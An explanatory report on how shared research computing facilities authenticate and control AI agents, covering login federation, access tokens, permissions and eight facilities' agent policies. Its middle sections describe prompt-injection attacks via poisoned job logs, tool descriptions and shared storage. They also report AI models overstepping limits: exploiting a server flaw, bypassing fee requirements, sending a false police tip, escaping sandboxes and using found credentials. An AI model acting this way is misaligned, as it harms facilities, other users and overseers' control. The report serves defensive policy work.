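# Authenticating AI agents on shared research infrastructure: identity, capability negotiation and access control

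## How research facilities identify users and control access today

A research facility is an organisation that runs computing, data or instrument services for many research projects. Supercomputing centres are the most familiar kind, and research clouds and scientific data archives work similarly. To use one, a person proves who they are, joins a project that has time or data there, and then types commands or submits work through a web page.

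AI agents now use the same services as researchers. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as running commands or calling services, to complete a task. A scientist might ask one to find out why a simulation crashed, correct the input file and run it again. The agent usually uses the login of the person who started it, so it goes through checks that facilities designed for people.

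### The shared cluster

Most supercomputers are clusters of hundreds or thousands of separate computers, called nodes, on one fast network. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layout of these high-performance computing (HPC) systems. Users arrive on a login node, a shared machine where they edit files, compile programs and prepare work. The heavy calculation happens on compute nodes, but users don't start programs there directly. Instead, they write a job, which is a script with a request for processor cores, memory, GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) and a maximum running time. A program called the scheduler manages the queue of jobs. It ranks each job by factors such as how long it has waited and how much computing the research group has used recently, then starts it when suitable nodes are free. Login and compute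 nodes share a file system, so a job can read input files that the user edited on the login node.

The Harvard cluster that Zheng and colleagues measured has more than 1,740 compute nodes. It received about 7.1 million jobs from 1,611 users between 7 July and 1 August 2026. Because so many users share a fixed amount of computing capacity, many facilities give each project an allocation, often measured in node-hours (one node for one hour).

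### From a university login to a running job

The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer with 5,280 GPUs and one of the more careful login systems now in service. *Agentic Ops* (Gilham, Flansburg and colleagues, 2026) reports about 850 projects and 3,800 users in July 2026. With more than 100 users for every member of the BriCS team, it helps that universities do part of the work of checking users.

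Suppose a chemist at another university joins a project on the machine. The chemist is first checked before logging in. Only the project's principal investigator can invite members, and under the rules in BriCS's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the chemist needs a professional or institutional email address because the institution that issued it accepts liability for what the chemist does. A student who graduates and leaves the university must also leave the service.

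The chemist opens the BriCS portal in a browser, chooses their university and enters their password on the university's own page, so BriCS never receives it. MyAccessID, a European login service for researchers, passes the result from the university back to the portal. Multi-factor authentication protects against a stolen password by requiring a further proof of identity. Dawn, a Cambridge supercomputer, also uses MyAccessID. According to the University of Cambridge's *User Dawn Access*, new users scan a code with a phone app, which from then on generates a one-time code for each visit to the portal.

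Logging in to the portal does not give the chemist access to the cluster. For that they need SSH, the standard way to open an encrypted command line on a remote machine. Following BriCS's *Log in (SSH and Clifton)*, the chemist runs Clifton, a small program on their laptop that opens the browser and asks for approval. A signing service then looks up the chemist's projects and signs a 12-hour certificate for their SSH key. When the chemist connects, the login node checks the certificate and opens a session in an account that belongs to one person on one project.

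Each session on the login node gets one processor core, 4 GiB of memory and at most 500 tasks. The chemist prepares an input file and submits a job to Slurm, the scheduler. Slurm checks the project's balance against the time requested, so a job that requests two nodes for ten hours needs a balance of 20 node-hours even if it finishes in one hour. If the balance is sufficient, the job waits its turn and then runs under the chemist's account for up to 24 hours, so it can still be running after the chemist's login certificate expires.

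BriCS built this system on zero trust, the principle that a request should not be trusted just because it comes from inside the facility's own network. The login services, compute nodes and administrators' tools sit in separate zones, and a person's role determines which zones they can reach. Access also expires by default. The certificate lasts 12 hours, and the project role ends with the project, except that members have 30 days to copy their data elsewhere.

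### Authentication and authorization

Authentication means verifying who or what is making a request. The chemist's university password, phone code and signed certificate all serve that purpose. Authorization means deciding whether an authenticated requester may do what it asks. The facility decides this by checking project membership, file permissions and the node-hour balance. If a thief uses the chemist's password and phone to log in as the chemist, authentication has failed. A project lead who gives a visitor write access to everyone's data has made an authorization mistake, which a stronger password would not prevent.

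One organisation can authenticate users while another decides what they may access. According to InCommon, the American federation of university logins, the OSG Consortium, which pools computing for researchers, left authentication to the researchers' home institutions. Its own staff could then concentrate on deciding who may use each of nearly 200 projects.

### Federated identity

In federated identity, a facility accepts logins verified by a user's home institution. The main difficulty is the number of technical agreements, since 100 universities and 50 services would need 5,000 if each pair made its own. The usual solution is a central broker that connects once to each university and service, which requires only 150 connections.

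The AARC (Authentication and Authorisation for Research and Collaboration) Blueprint Architecture is the reference design for such brokers in international research. *Final Blueprint Architectures version 2025* (Apweiler, Ardizzone and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current version, in which the broker is a proxy. Universities treat the proxy as another service requesting a login, while services treat it as the place where users log in. It also translates between SAML, the older standard that many university login systems use, and OpenID Connect, a newer one that suits web applications and programs. MyAccessID is a working example.

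The blueprint has five layers. The authentication layer consists of login systems. The attribute layer adds information the university does not have, such as the chemist's role in an international collaboration. The translation layer contains the proxy, the authorisation layer holds the access policies, and the last layer contains the services, from wikis to login shells and schedulers. The 2025 version also groups the work by function: identity management gives each person a lasting identifier, collaboration management keeps track of membership and roles, and service integration connects a facility's services to both. A researcher who moves to a new project can therefore keep the same identifier while their permissions change.

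In a footnote, Apweiler and colleagues add that "users" may include agents and robots. So the blueprint allows an AI agent to be a user in its own right, and facilities already have robot certificates and service accounts for unattended programs. But much of the surrounding machinery is still designed for human readers. For example, the proxy presents privacy notices and acceptable-use policies and records that the user has accepted them.

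CILogon is a similar broker in the United States. It takes a campus login in SAML and gives the research service an OpenID Connect token, which is a signed statement about the user. *Supporting Research Collaborations* (Koranda, 2026) reports that CILogon has more than 60,000 active users from over 800 organisations. CILogon can also handle command-line logins through a "device flow", in which the terminal displays a code and the user approves the login in a browser.

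Globus Auth is a login and token service from Globus, which many laboratories use to move and share data. It accepts more than 2,000 identity providers and reaches most universities through CILogon, another identity broker. Users can link several identities, so a researcher who logs in with a university account can use data that a national laboratory has reserved for holders of laboratory accounts, if the laboratory's service accepts the link. Any developer can use Globus Auth to protect a web service, which makes it important for programs that act on a person's behalf.

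### What an access token contains

A program that acts for the chemist should not need the chemist's password. OAuth 2.0, the standard that Globus Auth and most web services use, replaces the password with a short-lived credential called an access token. The chemist logs in and sees a consent page listing the actions the program would be allowed to take. If the chemist agrees, the login service issues a token, and the program attaches it to each request. The receiving service checks the token before it acts.

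The fields below matter most for access control. The example is a token for a facility API, a web interface through which programs submit jobs, move data and read status.

| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The login service that created the token | The facility's login service |
| Subject | The person or application the token identifies | The chemist's lasting identifier |
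| Audience | The service that should accept the token | The facility API |
| Scopes | Named permissions | Read data, submit jobs |
| Expiry | When the token stops being valid | One hour after issue |

A service should refuse the request if any field is wrong. The audience check stops someone who steals a wiki token from using it to submit jobs. Scopes limit the program to what the user agreed to, so a token that only permits reading data can't be used to delete it. The subject is especially important for agents because an application can also log in as itself, with its own identifier and secret. The subject is then the application, which doesn't inherit the chemist's permissions, so the facility has to grant it separate ones.

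Access tokens are normally bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use, and this is the main reason to keep them short-lived. *Recommendations for Token Lifetimes* (Hardt, Ardizzione and colleagues, 2025) recommends one hour by default. It sets a maximum of six hours for tokens that a service can verify from the signature alone, because the issuer cannot in practice cancel those early. The issuer can cancel tokens that services must check with it, so these may last up to 25 hours. A cancelled token may still work briefly, since Globus advises services to cache the result of a check for one to five minutes.

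Long jobs need longer-lasting credentials, such as refresh tokens, which let a program obtain new access tokens without another login. Hardt and colleagues recommend that a refresh token last 30 days, and 400 days at most. They justify the maximum as a way to confirm that the owner is still involved. When one service must call another on the same user's behalf, it can exchange the token it received for one that the next service accepts.

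### Permissions, roles and attributes

File permissions are the oldest of the controls in daily use. On a Unix-like system, every file has an owner and a group, and the owner sets whether the owner, the group and everyone else can read, write or execute it. A program normally has the permissions of the account that runs it, so if the chemist can delete last year's results, any script the chemist starts can too. BriCS limits what such programs can do. No user can run commands as root, the account that overrides all permissions. BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy* also gives each person a separate user ID for each project, so a program the chemist starts for one project does not automatically get the chemist's access to another.

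Role-based access control assigns permissions to roles and then assigns people to those roles. On Isambard, a principal investigator can invite members, while an ordinary member can run jobs but can't invite anyone. Administrators like this approach because a handful of roles is easier to review than thousands of individual permissions, and because removing someone's role removes all the permissions that came with it. However, roles are coarse, so two members of a project usually get the same access even when one needs far less.

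Attribute-based access control allows or denies a request based on current facts about the user and the request. Globus gives the example of a service that lets users from any institution read data but accepts jobs only from people at specific facilities who logged in with multi-factor authentication in the last 30 minutes. The service can get all these facts from the information that comes with the token. Whether a request comes from an agent could in principle be another attribute, provided that someone the facility trusts can vouch for it.

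### How agents reach a facility

The agents that researchers use most are coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Copilot. A coding agent works in a loop in which the model reads files, runs a command, looks at the output and decides what to do next. Scientists have automated their computing for decades, but conventional workflow programs follow steps or rules written in advance. According to *Attestation is All You Need* (2026), agents differ in that the plan can change while the work is under way.

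An agent is often a command-line program that runs under the user's account, either on the login node or on a laptop connected by SSH. It issues commands that the user could have typed. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) cites Aalto University in Finland, whose computing staff note that researchers use Claude Code and Codex to write code and manage jobs on the Triton cluster. Because the agent and the user share an account, the operating system cannot distinguish them by account name. Zheng and colleagues had to infer which was at work by tracing each process back to the program that started it.

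Some facilities have limited agents on login nodes, partly because agents keep long-running processes there, according to *Diamond Agent* (2026). BriCS goes further in *Using AI agents with Isambard*, telling users to keep the agent on their own machine, copy its suggested commands into a terminal, review them and run them by hand. This keeps a person in charge of every command but makes the agent much less useful. Zheng and colleagues doubt that a ban would work, since agents use the same shell, files and scheduler as everyone else.

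An agent can instead be a client of a facility API. It presents an access token and requests a named operation, such as submitting a job with certain settings, and the API can refuse anything outside the token's scopes. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* describes one such system, which combined a language model with facility APIs to run experiments across two user facilities at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

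Many agents now find and call such operations through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024. MCP standardises how an agent communicates with "servers", programs that offer tools and data (*Detecting Shadow AI*, 2026). By July 2026, developers were downloading the MCP software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). *LARA* (2026) describes a tool for Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. The developers wrote a short function that runs a calculation on a water molecule, with settings for the grid spacing, the number of nodes and whether to do only a trial run. MCP presents the function's name, description and settings to the model. When the model calls the tool, the software behind it submits a job to Fugaku.

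MCP does not determine whose authority an agent uses. A server on the user's own machine runs with the user's account permissions, so even if it lists only a few tools, it may have access to everything the account can reach. A remote server in front of a facility API can require a narrowly scoped token. Existing research systems differ in a similar way. *A Deterministic Security Runtime for LLM Agents on MPI and Batch-Scheduled HPC* (2026) finds that several agent frameworks give the agent the operator's own scheduler access, while others gate job submission. LARA is in the second group, since it gives the agent no shell and submits only fixed templates that have passed a trial run.

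### What the checks assume about the user

Facilities built these checks around someone who is present at login, works at human speed and means each command. Agents fit that picture badly.

A phone code proves that someone was present at login. An agent can then keep working unattended until the 12-hour certificate expires, and Zheng and colleagues saw agents at Harvard work through nights and weekends. BriCS forbids terminal sessions that stay alive after the user disconnects, because they would let a connection outlast its certificate. Its ban on circumventing the time limit expressly covers AI agents. Token guidance has a similar gap. Hardt and colleagues treat long automated sessions where the user is present only at the start, as in many agent tasks, as out of scope unless ordinary refresh tokens can support them.

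At Harvard, agents issued a median of 3.53 commands a minute, about 20.8 times the median of 0.17 for people. Users running agents were 19.5% of those observed but submitted 55.8% of the jobs. The cycle of submitting a job, inspecting it, editing and resubmitting sped up much less, from a median of 30.1 minutes to 16.3. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of the difference may come from the kind of researcher who adopts agents, but the load on shared machines is real either way. At Isambard, Gilham and colleagues found processes querying the scheduler's queue ten times a second, and one login node with 477 copies of a command that lists running programs. They also found agents whose tasks restarted as soon as staff killed them.

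Intention is the hardest of the three to check, because facilities have mostly never tried. When the chemist types a command, the facility assumes the chemist intended it, and holds the chemist and the university responsible. BriCS applies the same rule to work done with language models, so the human is responsible for whatever runs. It also reports that popular models have given users advice that conflicts with its acceptable-use policy. *Attestation is All You Need* observes that an agent, once launched, inherits the user's authority over files, tools and network connections, and that the system does not keep checking whether the agent's actions still serve the user's task. A misleading sentence in a job log could divert the agent, and the agent's requests would still arrive with a valid certificate, from the right account, within the project's node-hours.

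## What can go wrong when an agent holds valid credentials

An agent with a valid login can do harm in four ways. It can make an honest mistake, follow instructions that an attacker planted in text, go beyond its own instructions to finish a task, or obey a person who is breaking the rules. Its actions pass the login and permission checks in all four cases, because the account has permission for everything the agent does. The harmful decision has a different source in each case, so a control that limits one failure may do little about another.

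### Honest errors

Suppose the chemist asks an agent to repair a failed simulation and run it again. The agent tries to clear the failed run's output first, but deletes last month's results by mistake. The operating system allows this because the chemist has permission to delete those files. Aalto Scientific Computing's *AI Agents on HPC*, a guide for users of the Triton cluster, warns that agents can overwrite or delete files without asking at each step. It also notes that Triton's scratch storage, which holds working data, has no backup.

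Other mistakes affect everyone on the machine. Habits that are fine on a laptop can destabilise a cluster. Aalto's examples include agents that constantly query the scheduler to check on a job, or that submit tens of thousands of small jobs instead of combining them. Agents also invent plausible but wrong scheduler options because they lack information specific to Triton. If an agent misreads an error and submits 50 variants of a job that needs two nodes for ten hours, it can use 1,000 node-hours before the chemist looks at any of the results.

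Scientific errors are harder to notice because an agent can write code that runs without an error message but gives a wrong answer. File permissions and job limits will not catch these errors. Aalto tells users to review every change before they rely on it in research.

### The hijacked authorized agent

Prompt injection is text in a file, log or tool result that an agent mistakes for an instruction. It works because, as *Attestation is All You Need* notes, language models do not inherently distinguish trusted instructions from hostile text in the data they read.

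*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior*, a July 2026 paper by Jie Li of Texas Tech University, examines how an agent with valid credentials can be hijacked on a supercomputer. Li uses the term "hijacked authorized agent" for an agent that is diverted from the user's task by something it reads during ordinary work, while every step it takes stays within what the account and the agent's settings allow. The attacker does not need to steal a password or gain administrator rights, because the agent already has valid credentials.

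Li gives the example of an agent diagnosing a failed job in project A for a user who also belongs to project B. A poisoned log leads the agent to read project B's files or launch an unrelated job. The system may record this only as permitted activity by that user. The agent has gone beyond the debugging task, but the cluster can't enforce the task's limits because they exist only in the user's request.

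The definition assumes that the user launched the agent for a legitimate purpose, that its access is set up correctly, and that the scheduler and monitoring tools are trustworthy. The attacker can only influence what the agent reads, runs or receives, and can't become root or alter the model. Li sets these strict limits on the grounds that an attack that starts with stolen administrator access is a conventional security failure.

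Li lists five footholds that would be enough for an attack. The attacker could influence a scientific file that the agent will read, such as a simulation log or the metadata in a results file, or messages around the scheduler, including a job's error output and accounting notes. The attacker could also control a tool's description or output, write to shared storage such as a scratch folder or cache, or take over another agent that sends messages to this one. Some of these require very little access, since research groups routinely exchange data files and many clusters have folders that several users can write to.

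### Where the text enters and what it can damage

Li also describes five attack surfaces, the parts of the system where planted text enters the work. The first is shared storage. Text left in a results file or cache stays there until a later agent reads it, so the attacker and the victim don't have to be logged in at the same time.

Job logs are more dangerous in one respect, because an agent that reads them can usually also run scheduler commands. A successful injection could make it submit, enlarge or repeatedly resubmit jobs until the allocation is used up. *Attestation is All You Need* adds that schedulers often run several users' jobs on one node, where an attacker's job could leave text in a shared temporary folder for another user's agent to find.

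An agent needs the evidence in logs to repair a job, so it can't protect itself by ignoring them. Li mentions a multi-agent system that built and repaired more than 200 HPC software packages, with compiler errors and build logs determining each next step. Telling the agent to read logs but never follow advice in them doesn't work well either. Even logs that nobody has tampered with contain a lot of advice, such as a solver's suggestion to use a smaller time step, and a good repair often means following it.

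Attackers can also reach an agent through its tools, which on a cluster include software modules, scripts maintained by research groups and, increasingly, MCP servers. Li cites an experiment in which a malicious description was enough to steer an agent towards an attacker's tool. Scanning the tool's code would miss this, because the description can influence the agent before the code runs.

Leakage between projects depends heavily on how the facility sets up accounts. According to *Attestation is All You Need*, a user with access to three projects typically gives an agent access to all three datasets at once. The BriCS practice of giving each person a separate user ID per project would greatly reduce what a hijacked agent could reach.

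The last risk comes from agents working together. One writes a file, a second reads protected data, and a third sends material to its model provider as part of a normal request. Each agent's log looks ordinary, so a reviewer has to read all three together to see the leak.

### What existing controls verify and miss

Li compares the information that current controls provide with what a facility would need in order to recognise a hijacked agent.

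| Existing control | What it verifies | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Login, including federated and zero-trust systems | The user's identity and attributes | Whether an action came from the user's request or from planted text |
| File permissions and network zones | Which resources the account may use | Whether the current task needs those resources |
| Scheduler accounting and quotas | How much the account used | Whether the user wanted that work done |
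| Separation between users | That one user's processes and files stay apart from another's | An agent going astray inside one user's own session |
| Auditing of files and network traffic | Data moving over the channels it watches | Data leaving through an approved channel, such as a request to a model provider |
| Logs of each agent's actions | What the agent did | Whether the action served the task or the attacker |

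As Li says, the existing controls still reduce risk. A quota, for example, caps the loss regardless of why a job ran. *Attestation is All You Need* is more pessimistic and argues that even a sandbox, a restricted environment that separates a program from the rest of the machine, gives limited protection because the agent still needs files, tools and a network connection. A sandbox does give limited protection against the injection itself, but one containing only project A's folder would still stop the agent in Li's example from reading project B.

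*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* is a position paper. It tests no model and doesn't estimate how often a hijacking would succeed. Li is developing a benchmark called TaskBound to measure that. In November 2026, Li and colleagues described AEGIS, a system that checks agents' behaviour against their tasks at runtime.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

An agent can also exceed its authority with no attacker involved, by working around an obstacle in a way nobody approved. On a cluster, the chemist's agent might lack permission to read an input file, find a colleague's access token in a badly protected folder, and use it to finish the repair.

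Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes several cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026). They are of four kinds: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting around a token or fee requirement for data, and evading the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies.

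Claude Mythos Preview ran commands on a server when its own tools were deliberately limited or an outside service it needed was unavailable. The server belonged to a university, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Cuts Live Internet Access for Internal AI Tests* (2026). Missing permissions and broken services are routine on a research cluster, so this is the most relevant of the cases.

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip through a police department's online form for tips about an unsolved murder. It had instructions not to enter personal data, create accounts, make purchases or submit anything destructive. This was partly an honest error, since the instructions did not specifically mention forms, and it shows how easily a list of prohibitions can leave something out. Anthropic did not find the tip until 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

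Anthropic describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal, and it has cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a test with more serious results, in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, so these results don't show how often an ordinary research agent would misbehave.

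Severe cases appear to be rare in Anthropic's records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. However, many of the agents in those transcripts may never have had a chance to reach an outside system, so the result is less reassuring than the size of the search suggests.

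Newer models may be less prone to escaping sandboxes. Kovacs reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (2026) that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 less likely to do so in controlled tests. A facility's exposure therefore probably depends in part on which model its users choose, and users can change models without telling anyone. The improvement may also not carry over fully to a research cluster, where the obstacles are different.

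Models also exploit mistakes in the surrounding system. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a review of recent internal evaluations that found models taking advantage of various configuration errors, though none broke out of a correctly configured sandbox. Shared clusters accumulate such errors over the years, such as a folder that everyone can read because someone once needed to share a file quickly. People may never notice the folder, but an agent looking for a missing input could find it within minutes.

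### People who use agents for forbidden work

Sometimes the user is misusing their access and the agent is following their instructions. A project member might have an agent run a private company's calculations on a university allocation or search other people's folders for unpublished results. Li's threat model leaves this out because it assumes a legitimate user. People could do these things before agents, but an agent can write the scripts for someone who doesn't know how and keep working overnight.

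Model developers block some dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model and that Fable, the version open to everyone, has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Pogorelec reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) that these safeguards block penetration testing (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) and most biology research tasks. Such safeguards are of limited use to a facility, because a calculation for a private company looks like any other chemistry calculation, and a user who is refused can try another model.

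The facility therefore has to hold the user responsible, as BriCS and Aalto Scientific Computing both do. The user could still blame a planted instruction, and the facility would struggle to disprove that claim without a record of what the user asked the agent to do.

### Incidents at research facilities

The Isambard incidents that BriCS has described involved overload. Aalto's guide lists possible problems on Triton but reports no actual cases, and Li's position paper cites no real hijacking on a cluster. The university server in Anthropic's report comes closer, but Anthropic has not named the organisations involved, and the server may not be part of a research cluster.

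A lack of public cases is weak evidence that agents are safe. If someone hijacks an agent, the facility's records may show only a valid user running permitted commands, so staff could miss it. Overload is much easier to notice because other users complain.

### Controls that could limit each failure

Li's main proposal is task-scoped authority, which gives the agent access only to what the current task needs. This would help with most of the failures above, including honest errors. Li also recommends labelling each piece of text the agent reads with its source, checking tool descriptions as well as code, and limiting how much of an allocation a diverted agent can use.

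| Failure | Example | Control that could limit it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error with files | The agent deletes last month's results | Write access only to the task's folder, plus backups | Mistakes inside that folder |
| Honest error with jobs | The agent submits 50 wrong variants | A cap on jobs and node-hours for each task | Waste below the cap |
| Prompt injection | A log diverts the agent to another project | Task-scoped access and source labels on what the agent reads | Harm within the task, such as a changed scientific setting |
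| Exceeding instructions | The agent uses a colleague's token | A list of permitted actions, and tokens stored where agents can't read them | Configuration errors nobody has found |
| Forbidden work by a person | A member runs a company's calculations | A named accountable person, usage reviews and suspension | Work that resembles the approved project |

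## Setting the facility's rules for agents

Before building any of these controls, a facility has to decide how much an agent may do without human involvement. It can ban agents, allow them if the user approves each action, let them work unattended within fixed limits, or admit them as registered users of a facility API. Many facilities combine these options, for example by requiring approval for job submission but not for editing files.

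### Four degrees of autonomy

Drexel URCF's *AI agents and Picotte* asks users to keep agents off Drexel University's Picotte cluster until the university settles how AI tools may handle its data and computers. Fred Hutch, a cancer research centre in Seattle, prohibits any AI tool on its cluster that sends prompts or data to an outside server, which rules out most coding agents as people normally run them. Researchers there may still use AI to write workflow files, which they review and run themselves. Fred Hutch points out that other people can rerun such a file, unlike a series of improvised job submissions.

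A ban on agents is harder to enforce than to write because agents share their users' accounts. *Agentic Coding Best Practices*, from MIT's computer science laboratory (CSAIL), describes a narrower ban there, in which a script kills agents and code editors on the scheduler's login servers. The script can't find an agent that runs on a laptop and sends commands over SSH.

Under the approval option, the agent proposes a command and waits for the user to accept it. *Using Agentic Coding Assistants*, from the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NSF NCAR), tells users never to turn on automatic acceptance on shared systems, so that they can catch a runaway submission loop or a mass deletion before it happens. The facility needs no new software, and its staff mainly have to write guidance and follow up on problems. However, staff can't see whether users read a command before accepting it.

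An agent confined to fixed limits can work unattended overnight, but someone has to build and test those limits. LUMI, a European supercomputer in Finland, supplies a ready-made container for agents, a packaged environment that can restrict the files a program sees. Clemson University's *AI Code Assistants on Palmetto* takes a simpler approach, requiring users to start the agent inside a scheduled job so that the job's limits on cores, memory and time also apply to the agent. Some facilities set aside separate machines. According to ORNL's *ExCL August Meeting 2026* (2026), an experimental computing laboratory at Oak Ridge plans a dedicated virtual machine for Claude, where sub-agents (helper agents that Claude starts) and long-running jobs can continue after the user closes the program.

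Registration gives the agent its own identity at a facility API. Staff could then withdraw the agent's access without disabling the user's login. Registration takes the most work, because the facility has to run the API, register agents and persuade people to use it. In *YOL-No*, a talk for users of a Wisconsin computing centre, Ross (2026) warns that users will want their own tools even when staff provide controlled access.

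General-purpose clusters have little experience with registered agents. *Hello Computer* (Lentner, 2026) lists separate identities for agents and people as an open question at Purdue University, where agents currently act as the user. The nearest precedent is the service account, which the University of Maine's *HPC Acceptable Use Policy* allows in some cases if the project lead arranges it with an administrator.

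### What eight facilities have published

The University of Arizona's *Policy on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Agents and Autonomous Workflows* is the strictest of the eight. It prohibits any workflow in which an agent acts repeatedly, without a human approving each action, until it reaches a goal. That covers editing code, running it and trying again, resubmitting jobs, and directing sub-agents. Safeguards that exist only in the agent's instructions don't count as human oversight. The university's *Agentic AI* still lets an agent run commands that the user has explicitly reviewed and approved.

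NERSC, the US Department of Energy's computing centre in Berkeley, treats an agent as having the same permissions as its user. It recommends giving the agent write access to only one working directory and keeping other files outside it. This protects those files from damage but doesn't keep them confidential, because the agent can still read any file the user can. NERSC also recommends sub-agents for narrow tasks, such as analysing a long error log.

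Purdue's computing centre, RCAC, describes its position in *Agentic AI at RCAC* as "proactive engagement, not prohibition". Its *Acceptable Use & Etiquette* holds users accountable for everything an agent does, as if they had typed it. Its *Best Practices & Limitations* separates research from operations. An agent may iterate fairly freely on analysis code or a draft job script, because mistakes there are usually obvious and do little harm, but the user should review every command that deletes data, cancels jobs or changes permissions.

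The table adds FASRC (Harvard's research computing group), CHTC (the Wisconsin centre where Ross works) and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) near Chicago, which covers agents in its *AI Guidance*. FASRC's *Cluster Computing* gives the date of the Harvard page. Most of the other pages are undated, although facilities revise them often.

| Facility | Date | Autonomy | Where agents may run |
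|---|---|---|---|
| University of Arizona | Undated | User approves commands and jobs; no autonomous loops or sub-agents | No sustained or heavy work on login nodes |
| NERSC | Undated | Free work in one directory; approval to go beyond it; full access only in an isolated container | Login nodes, for light work |
| Purdue RCAC | Undated | Freedom for research, review for operations; no unattended job submission | Login nodes, for light work, or the user's computer |
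| FASRC | 8 July 2026 | Active monitoring; a sandbox or container where possible | Limited numbers on login nodes |
| CHTC | Undated | User reviews commands; no long unattended runs | Login nodes, for light work |
| Aalto Scientific Computing | Undated | User stays present and reviews actions | A separate login server for coding tools |
| NSF NCAR | Undated | User approves commands; no automatic acceptance | Login nodes, for light work |
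| ALCF | Undated | Allowed without support; no stated limit | Compute nodes recommended |

These eight are a convenience sample. Seven are American, and all publish their guidance in English, so the table can't show how common each approach is worldwide. Written rules also aren't evidence that users comply. FASRC requires active monitoring, yet the Harvard agents that Zheng and colleagues observed kept working through nights and weekends. Some users may have been monitoring their agents at those times, but probably not all were.

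### What a ban on shared accounts means for agents

ALCF's *Addendum to Argonne National Laboratory's Information Technology Access Agreement* (18 May 2026) bans group accounts and the sharing of accounts or passcode tokens. It doesn't mention agents, but ALCF's separate guidance allows them, so running an agent in your own session presumably doesn't count as sharing an account.

Other arrangements are more doubtful. If a laboratory set up one account for an agent that several members direct, the account would closely resemble a group account. A cloud-hosted agent that holds a user's login is also hard to reconcile with the ban.

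LUMI covers the second case under its rule against sharing credentials. LUMI's *AI agent guide* lets users run an agent on their own workstation, even with SSH keys stored there. They may not give credentials to an agent on a system they don't control, or let such an agent send commands through a server they have started on LUMI. The rule depends on who controls the computer that runs the agent. It protects the credential, but a language model in a company's data centre may still choose every command.

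ALCF could sensibly adopt the same interpretation, but it should state this in writing. A facility that wants to register agents shared by several people would also need to exempt those agents from any ban on group accounts.

### Approval and approval fatigue

Arizona and NERSC disagree about how much to rely on human approval. Arizona requires it because agents may behave unpredictably, get around safeguards or act in ways that are hard to reconstruct. Arizona has good reason to distrust written instructions, because Ross shows in a slide how a user can add a file to a project folder telling the agent to ignore the instructions above it.

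NERSC is worried about approval fatigue, in which a person approves so many routine actions that a request no longer works as a warning. It prefers to let the agent work freely inside a sandbox and ask for approval only for actions outside it.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the most direct test of whether human approval stops dangerous commands. An outside firm hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

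Anthropic published these figures to support an automatic check that it sells. The testers were not working on their own projects, and a chemist protecting years of results might read more carefully. Testers who got through 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. But even the early rate is far too low for a facility to rely on.

Independent evidence supports this. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warnings alone may not help much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed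 to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval.

Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that the necessary information may not be in the action itself. On a cluster, a request to submit `run.sh` doesn't show how many nodes the script requests or which files it will overwrite. The user has to open the script, as NSF NCAR recommends.

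Even if users don't read approval requests carefully, requiring approval prevents an agent from submitting 50 jobs while its user is asleep. A facility loses that protection when approval is turned off. Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user had already chosen another setting. In this mode, a second AI system, called a classifier, reviews each action in place of the user. A researcher who installs Claude Code and keeps the default settings could therefore break NCAR's rule without noticing.

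The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, so it reviews that kind of command much better than a tired person does. It checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A valid job with the wrong input file fits none of these categories but could still waste a week's allocation.

NERSC's preferred sandbox has problems too. Purdue RCAC warns that containers on its clusters include the user's real home and scratch directories with write access, so an agent inside one can still delete the user's files. The sandboxes built into coding agents often don't work on shared login nodes. NERSC's *Getting started with Codex on Perlmutter* tells users to install an older version of Codex because recent ones have a sandbox bug on its file systems. Codex's sandbox restricts the commands Codex runs and any programs they start,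 but it doesn't restrict submitted batch jobs, because the scheduler starts them on another machine.

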